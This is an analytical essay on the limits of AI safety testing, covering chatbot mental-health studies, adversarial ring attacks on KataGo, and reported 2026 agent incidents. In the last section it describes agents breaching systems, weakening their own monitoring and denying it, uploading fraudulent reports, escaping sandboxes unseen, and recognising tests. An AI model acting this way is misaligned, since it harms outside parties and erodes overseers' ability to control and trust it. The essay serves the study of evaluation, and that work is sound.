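A grader can recognise flattery in a single reply, but some other failures appear only after many messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025 after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, describes one of them. It says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

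Long conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 replies, a user who needs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure. According to OpenAI's statement, the chance of failure per reply also rises as the conversation gets longer. Testing each question in a new conversation measures only the failure rate at the start of a conversation.

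*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged the thoughts in a third of cases.

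Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues think safeguards may degrade as conversations go on, but also that these subjects may keep people talking. The logs are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also come only from people who were harmed, so they cannot be used to determine how often long conversations end badly or whether harmless ones contain just as much flattery.

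Copying helps with part of this problem, because a developer can save a conversation after 500 messages and have the model write the next reply as many times as it likes. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. An addendum to a model's system card describes OpenAI's later test conversations, which are typically very long and include bad replies from past models in the earlier turns.

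Those earlier replies limit what the test can show, because what a user writes in message 300 depends on what the chatbot wrote in message 299. A different model might have calmed the user down long before message 500, or made things worse sooner. Generating more replies to message 500 cannot show which would have happened.

Some warning signs are also spread over several conversations. ChatGPT can now use short safety summaries of earlier chats, and OpenAI reports that these summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

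### How many users are in distress?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users show signs of a mental-health crisis. The third column below converts the shares into numbers of people, using the figure of about 800 million weekly users from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

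| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added up. The weekly figures cannot be added up either, because many of the same people may show signs week after week.

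These large numbers do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts are common enough without chatbots that only a comparison can reveal an increase, as with heart attacks among people taking Vioxx. If 0.06% of these users would have shown signs of psychosis or mania anyway, ChatGPT would account for about 80,000 of the 560,000, and if 0.07% would have, it would account for none. OpenAI's estimate would be 0.07% in both cases.

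The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI compares its detection to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users would produce a figure of 0.07% even if nobody was ill. OpenAI's detection will also miss people who never mention their symptoms. Clinicians disagreed about whether the model's replies were acceptable, agreeing with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

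Medical records have different gaps. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental-health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in most of the 28 cases and to have set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three.

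Bergson and colleagues say their figure of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's figures, which include 0.01% of messages. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of all messages. Their figure could also be far too low, since the search could find only cases where the notes mentioned AI.

They also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but they do not claim that the model caused them. More than half of the study period falls after that date, and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout, so most cases would probably have come after it whichever model people used.

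### The model can be reset, but the person cannot

Researchers must measure what happens to users to find out whether a chatbot harms them. They can reset the model after a test, but the user still remembers the conversation and may have lost sleep, quarrelled with a friend or stopped taking medication because of it. Researchers therefore need many people, a comparison group and enough time for the harm to develop, as they do when testing a drug.

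*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials of this kind, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice), making nine groups of about 109 people each.

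For the same amount of use, people with either voice version ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, but these advantages disappeared with heavier use. People assigned personal subjects became slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. The differences in loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

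Most worryingly, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers assigned only the version and the subject, and let participants decide how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more.

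Averaged over all nine groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT caused these changes, because every group used it and the holidays or the season might have had the same effect. Merck's VIGOR trial had a similar limitation because it had no placebo group.

### Trials with a group that goes without

By 2026, so many people used chatbots that it was easier to have users give them up than to find people who had never tried one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 AI services in their browsers. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks.

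The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and reported seeing more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment. The experiment found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being.

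This is better evidence of cause and effect than the link with heavy use in the OpenAI–MIT trial, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, which may have influenced their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Every participant had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who rely on it most may be missing.

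Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of flattery in a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest used no AI for the study. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, but they did not spend less time with other people.

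The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, so the model began each one with no memory of the participant. Even so, people who talked to the sycophantic version felt more and more understood by it as the weeks passed. A test in which neither the model nor the user remembers earlier conversations could not have detected this.

Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 people talk to their altered models every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 have a single conversation. The friendlier versions left people about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when the conversations ended. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health.

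Other trials have found no harm, or even a benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, lasted 21 days and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among students who had Flourish, a well-being app, than among those without it. The effect seems to depend a good deal on the product, so a trial of one chatbot may be a poor guide to the effects of another, or of the same one after an update.

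Harm that takes more than a month to appear needs longer studies, and these lose participants. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. About a year later they reached 439 of them again, so it is unknown how the other 743 were doing. Those who had remained closely involved with their chatbots reported lower well-being, which the researchers attributed mostly to spending less time with other people. But the second survey measured involvement, social contact and well-being all at once, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots.

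All of these studies are much too small to detect the rarest and worst outcomes. At a rate of 0.07%, we would expect fewer than one of the 981 people in the OpenAI–MIT trial to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take a trial of about 67,000 people, roughly the size of Merck's RotaTeq trial. A chatbot developer could easily find that many. It already randomises users between models in A/B tests and could compare how often signs of a crisis appear in each group.

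Such a test would still have no group that went without a chatbot. The detector's false alarms would occur in both groups and make a real difference between them look smaller. The test would also have no data on people after they stopped using ChatGPT, including those in hospital.

### Simulated users

A language model can also simulate the user. Unlike a person, a simulated user can be copied and reset, so a developer can run thousands of long conversations overnight. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

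*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses a scripted user whose delusions worsen and come to involve the AI itself. It sorts the models' behaviour over time into four patterns. The fixed script makes models easy to compare, but the user can't calm down after a good answer. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds simulated users from real people's posts and tracks their delusional language as the conversation continues. Adjusting the chatbot's replies based on a running score of that language greatly weakened the effect it was studying.

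These tests are reliable only if the simulated users behave like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed little realistic frustration or confusion, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave more favourable feedback. A developer relying on them could therefore overestimate both how often its product succeeds and how highly people would rate it.

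Simulated conversations can look convincing individually but differ greatly from real ones as a group. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole collections, using about 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of use, and finds that simulated users miss some of the behaviour particular to each area. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tests 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and finds a large gap between simulated and real behaviour. Combining simulators with different strengths reduced the gap, but running one simulator more often would not, because it would keep producing the same narrow range of users.

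Simulated users are most useful for finding out what a model does late in a difficult conversation. A model that encourages a simulated user to stop taking medication has a fault worth fixing, however unrealistic the user is. When a simulated user seems fine after 500 messages, that is much weaker evidence that a real person would be fine. All three comparisons with real people used ordinary tasks. The most relevant comparison would require leading vulnerable people into delusions to see whether the simulator had predicted their reactions, which would be unethical.

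## Go programs: losing positions found by search

Simulated users may behave unlike real people, but the rules of the board game Go define every possible input. A Go program can play itself as often as its developers' computers allow, and every game has a clear result. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, had played 56.6 million games against itself by 2022 and was stronger than any human. Researchers then trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs could beat that opponent.

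In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Filling a group's last liberty captures it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The search tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than about 128 visits it plays better than any human.

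### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo so that it could not learn, then trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. A program that trains by playing itself predicts its opponent's moves with its own network. The adversary instead predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network, and it learned only from its own side of each game.

The adversary started against an early, weak version of KataGo because it would have learned very little from losing every game to a strong one. Whenever it won more than half of its games, the researchers moved it to a stronger version. After it reached the strongest, they raised KataGo's visits in steps, up to 131,072.

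This method first found a loophole. The adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing at a moment when ending the game meant losing under the computer rules. The researchers added a rule against passing too early, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness, which also worked on KataGo without the patch:

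| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. The researchers also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost, each taken from the last point where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

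### The ring

In a typical game, the adversary first builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Someone who had played Go for a few months might see how to save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

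David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Information about a group spreads from stone to stone, and in a ring it eventually returns to where it started. If the network cannot detect this, it will count far more liberties than the ring has. Nobody has confirmed this explanation.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the adversary's method by studying its games. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest bot then available on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used rings to beat several other leading programs. KataGo's weakness therefore covered a whole class of positions that a person could learn to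 produce, rather than a single unusual sequence of moves.

### Why 56.6 million games did not reveal it

Tromp calculates in *The Number of Legal Go Positions* that Go has about 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions. If each of KataGo's 56.6 million games passed through 300 positions, the games covered at most 17 billion, or about one legal position in 10^160. According to KataGo's training site, the public training run that began in November 2020 had on its own produced 93.4 million games by April 2026, but even with those games the fraction is effectively zero.

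That fraction cannot explain the weakness, though, because almost all the positions in which KataGo plays brilliantly were also new to it. A neural network can handle a new position if it has learned from enough similar ones, but rings are very uncommon in normal play, so KataGo lacked examples of them. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an earlier gap of this sort, a famous Go problem on which modern programs all failed, and an attempt to train KataGo specifically on that problem.

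If KataGo had never lost a ring in those 56.6 million games, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such losses at about 1 in 19 million, but only for games against itself. KataGo lost 97.3% of its games against an opponent that built rings on purpose. Even when a ring formed in self-play, the player that could have captured it may not have tried, because both players were the same program and probably misjudged it in the same way.

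### Searching instead of sampling

Self-play samples the games that KataGo tends to produce, whereas the adversary's training was a search, because the result of each game influenced what it tried next. Suppose a trap takes ten correct moves, with ten options for each. A tester trying complete sequences at random has a 1 in 10 billion chance of success per attempt, but one who learns after every move whether it was right needs at most 100 attempts. Go doesn't give such clear feedback, but playing weaker versions of KataGo first gave the adversary some early wins to learn from.

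The adversary trained on 1.01 million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's, a higher proportion mainly because the later games were against a version of KataGo that searched deeply before each move.

This search was possible because KataGo could be copied. The frozen copy did not learn from its defeats, so the adversary could keep probing the same weakness, and the copies that people used at home were unaffected. Doctors could not have searched for Vioxx's harms by using each heart attack to choose the next patient. They could have searched in animals, but animals are a substitute for patients, while the frozen copy was the same program that people used.

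The researchers could also easily tell when the program had lost a game. Chatbot developers often lack this advantage, because a search for harmful advice depends on a grader and may find only answers that the grader wrongly marks as harmful.

### Three repairs and the attacks that followed

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 400 games against a May 2023 version using 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

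Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

- **Training on ring positions.** This was KataGo's own repair, which Wu had continued and expanded.
- **Repeated attack and repair.** The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the repaired KataGo, for nine rounds.
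- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a new program with a transformer, the design behind large language models, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | How the new adversary won | Defended program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
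| Ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. All the other attacks use rings. A human would find the different kinds of ring about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to handle one kind still failed against another. The transformer, playing at 512 visits, lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo.

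The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo won most games against every earlier adversary when it used at least 16 visits. More search also helped against some of the new ones. FAR.AI, the research group behind the study, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the adversary in the table's first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But attacking often took much less computing than building the defended program. The gift adversary took about 6% as much as its target, and the one that made long rings took less than 5%.

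### When a search finds nothing

The nine rounds also show that a failed search can mislead a developer into thinking a repair has worked. The adversaries trained in rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat, but the final adversary beat all of those versions, even when KataGo searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those versions were no safer than the others, and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies.

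The same thing happened with the final version. The adversary that made long rings won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and more training no longer improved its results. The program looked nearly safe at that setting, judging by that search alone. But the adversary from the ninth round won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, even though the extra visits should have made KataGo harder to beat.

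The rule of three cannot be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate after a failed search, because a search chooses each attempt based on earlier ones. A million failed attempts may all be variations on one bad idea. Failed searches are more informative if several teams try different methods and show that their methods can find deliberately planted weaknesses, but even then another method might succeed.

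### KataGo since 2024

The win rates above are for programs from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has changed since then. Its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026. The May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training transformers. By August, KataGo had released transformer networks for general use. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that analyses players' games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

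It is unclear whether KataGo still misjudges rings. The release notes from April 2025 to May 2026 do not mention a fix, but new training games might fix the problem without a software change. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that was weaker than KataGo, and they left open the possibility that a much deeper one would not have the problem. Fewer mistakes in ordinary fights would not prove that the problem is gone, since KataGo was already superhuman in those when the adversary beat it. A convincing test would be to train new adversaries against the 2026 networks.

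### Would an ordinary player ever see it?

Go players had practised against KataGo and analysed their games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited rings before they did. The weakness probably made no difference to someone reviewing a normal game. The 97.3% is the failure rate against an opponent trained to cause the failure, so it is almost no guide to how often ordinary users would meet it. Estimating that rate requires a sample of ordinary games, or a forecast from a smaller test, as Jones and colleagues do for language models.

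A developer who finds a failure by searching therefore still has to decide whether it matters. A weakness that only a trained adversary can exploit is a minor problem in a program used for practice, but a serious one in a program that guards a bank account, because a thief would have a reason to search for it. How often the failure occurs in use can also change once people know about the weakness. After Wang and colleagues published their attack, players began building rings on purpose to beat Go bots, whereas publishing RotaShield's side effect did not make it more common.

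## AI agents in 2026: incidents in use and models that recognise tests

Testing AI agents is riskier than testing KataGo, whose losses affect no one outside the computer, because an agent is a language model that can act through other software. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had gone beyond the limits of a test.

Agents can browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). They work in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a request to open a file, and ordinary software carries it out. The software then adds the result to the text the model is reading, and the model writes its next instruction.

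### What a long run costs

A chatbot replies in seconds, but an agent may spend hours on one task. A developer can run thousands of copies side by side, so the time alone is not a serious obstacle, but the cost is harder to avoid. The table applies the rule of three, using invented prices of $20 for a long task and one cent for a single reply.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost, long tasks | Cost, single replies |
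|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $6,000 | $3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60,000 | $30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $6 million | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $600 million | $300,000 |

At these prices, a developer could test single replies almost without limit, but could run only about as many agent tests as drug and vaccine trials have participants. OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra was about that size. If a kind of misbehaviour never appeared in those tasks, its true rate could still be about 1 in 18,000.

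Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unauthorised action, a task of 500 steps has about a 5% chance of at least one. A developer can save money by storing the state of a task at step 400 and rerunning it from there, which is useful if failures tend to start at a known point, such as when a website refuses a request. But the website also has to be in the same state for each rerun, and the developer usually can't control that because the website belongs to someone else.

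A developer can test an agent on imitation websites or let it use the real internet. AISI used the real internet for a test of hacking ability, so that its agents would have the tools a real attacker has. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people, outside their task. Resetting the agents could not undo the effects on those people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and had resumed most of its testing by October, with tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during each run.

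### Nineteen cases and a Medicare portal

OpenAI's problems with its agents became public in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The company published a longer account in August. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems during internal tests, and that some had tried to hide what they did. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says that OpenAI and Anthropic largely blamed both operational mistakes that gave agents internet access and tasks so hard that the agents cheated.

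On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on disclosing such behaviour. By 16 October its disclosure page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had often taken months to discover or disclose them.

The Australian government announced one of the June breaches in September. An experimental OpenAI model was trying to find government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When it had difficulty, it gained access to non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. OpenAI said the model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in its public products (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). OpenAI has found no evidence that the model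 reached anyone's medical records. The company discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face incident, and told Australia in September through a general email address. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the breach and the response.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

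| What the agent did | When | Discovered | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered non-public parts of the Medicare service | June | Mid-August | Training and evaluation |
| Took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission | June | By mid-October | Research task scored by another model |
| Paid with cryptocurrency that nobody had given it to use | 26 June | September | Testing |
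| Turned off automatic alerts to the security team | 3 October | By 20 October | Internal coding |
| Removed monitoring from a program, then denied it | By 6 October | 6 October | Internal coding |
| Tried to upload fraudulent reports while grading an evaluation | 6 October | By mid-October | Evaluation |

None of these cases came from a member of the public using a released product. The six reports from September also concerned training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rate the two monitoring cases among its most severe.

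So most of these failures occurred during tests or training, and OpenAI missed them for weeks or months because nobody was checking for them. Merrell's distribution of thalidomide to American doctors failed as a trial for the same reason.

In the hospital-bed case, the model that scored the task did not consistently treat the unauthorised access as a problem. Such a lapse can do more harm in AI training than in a drug trial, because a scoring program that misses cheating may reward the model for it, whereas a drug doesn't change when doctors overlook an injury. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher quoted by Forlini, thinks this kind of reward may have led to the Hugging Face breach.

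OpenAI had some warning of the October behaviour from its simulated coding tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the serious misbehaviour included switching off monitoring. But it was still developing tests specifically for models' tendency to evade monitoring. The company said the behaviour could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, and that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

OpenAI had earlier paused its staff's use of an unreleased model so that it could build new safeguards. The blog thezvi praised the pause but argued that safeguards do not fix the underlying fault if a model still gets round its restrictions to finish a task whenever it can.

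### Nineteen out of how many?

OpenAI has not said how many runs produced the 19 cases. The rate would be about 1 in 53,000 if there were a million runs, and about 1 in 53 million if there were a billion. Some cases probably remain undiscovered. The concentration in May and June may reflect which old records OpenAI searched, or that it later cut off live internet access during training and evaluation. It therefore does not show that the models of those months were the worst.

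Counts from different companies are also hard to compare. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents probably happened in real use. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count may be higher because it published more cases, rather than because its agents misbehaved more often.

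The closest figure to a rate comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents earlier in 2026. Over about five months, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised moderately severe alerts in about 1,000, or fewer than 1 in 10,000. Many of those sessions were deliberate tests. None received the highest rating, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. However, the figure covers coding work, and many of the cases above arose in training and evaluation, which OpenAI did not fully monitor until after the incidents.

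Monitors can also miss escapes. AISI asked models to try to get out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitoring program watched their actions but could not read their written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safety protections switched off, refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

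These models were following instructions, so the 45% measures the monitor's performance, not how often models try to escape without being told to. It still affects what a developer can conclude from a clean record, because if a monitor catches only 55% of bad actions, the rule-of-three upper limit on their rate is nearly twice as high.

Developers can also look for chatbot failures in how users react. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a model to search for user responses that suggest something went wrong, because some failures appear only under the full range of real use. This should work less well for agents, because the person harmed is often not the user. In the Medicare incident, for example, nobody at the service was using OpenAI's model.

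### Models that suspect a test

Patients know when they are in a clinical trial, so they may take their tablets more regularly or mention symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. But the drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and patients cannot protect their liver from it by behaving differently. In a double-blind trial, the effects of being observed should also be similar in both groups and mostly cancel out when researchers compare the groups.

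An AI model may recognise that it is being tested. Comparing two models does not remove the effect of this on test results, because one may recognise tests more often than the other. Recent models also seem to be getting better at recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

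Anthropic reported something similar about Mythos 5.2 in November. It tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often it used passwords, other credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rate as 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for another recent model, Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

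The fall from 39% to 3.1% is unlikely to be due to chance. By the power formula used for Vioxx, about 16 scenarios per model would be enough to detect a drop that large, whereas detecting the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would take about 120,000. The test therefore has enough repetition, but it is harder to establish whether Mythos 5.2 would behave as well if it did not suspect a test.

In one of its tests, AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

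### What a million reruns would measure

Let r be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test. If its failure rate is q₁ in those runs and q₀ in the others, the test as a whole will show a failure rate of

r × q₁ + (1 − r) × q₀

To predict behaviour in ordinary use, a developer mainly needs q₀, because models seem to mistake only a small share of real conversations for tests. The illustration below uses an r of 96% and an overall failure rate of 3.1%. These figures come from two different tests, so the results are not estimates for Mythos 5.2.

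| Effect of suspecting a test | Failure rate when suspicious | Failure rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents every failure | 0% | 78% |
| Halves the failure rate | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Causes every failure | 3.2% | 0% |

A possible explanation for the last row is that a model breaks a rule because its reasoning led to the conclusion that the sandbox is fake and the action can't hurt anyone.

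A million independent runs would measure the overall 3.1% to within about 0.03 percentage points, but all four rows would fit the result equally well. To learn how the model behaves outside that test, the developer would have to separate the runs in which the model was suspicious from the rest.

Even then, if the model never failed in a million runs but was suspicious in 96% of them, only 40,000 runs would bear directly on q₀. The upper limit on q₀ would then be about 75 in a million instead of 3 in a million. If those 40,000 runs came from a few unusually convincing prompts, the limit would be even higher.

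Runs in which a model suspects a test are hard to separate from the others because the model may not write its suspicion down. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour. AISI found that Astra could solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

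### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise. The 96% also includes every case in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it believed it was.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's sandbox, although it presumably voiced suspicion less often, so a low failure rate does not seem to require frequent suspicion. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. If recognising a test greatly improved behaviour, GPT-6.2 Astra's scores should have risen, unless its underlying behaviour had worsened by a similar amount. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but either explanation could account for that. OpenAI had also predicted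 the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly well from simulated coding tasks.

However, AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored. OpenAI is also concerned that a model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The evidence shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it is for a particular model and test, and the table shows how much depends on its size.

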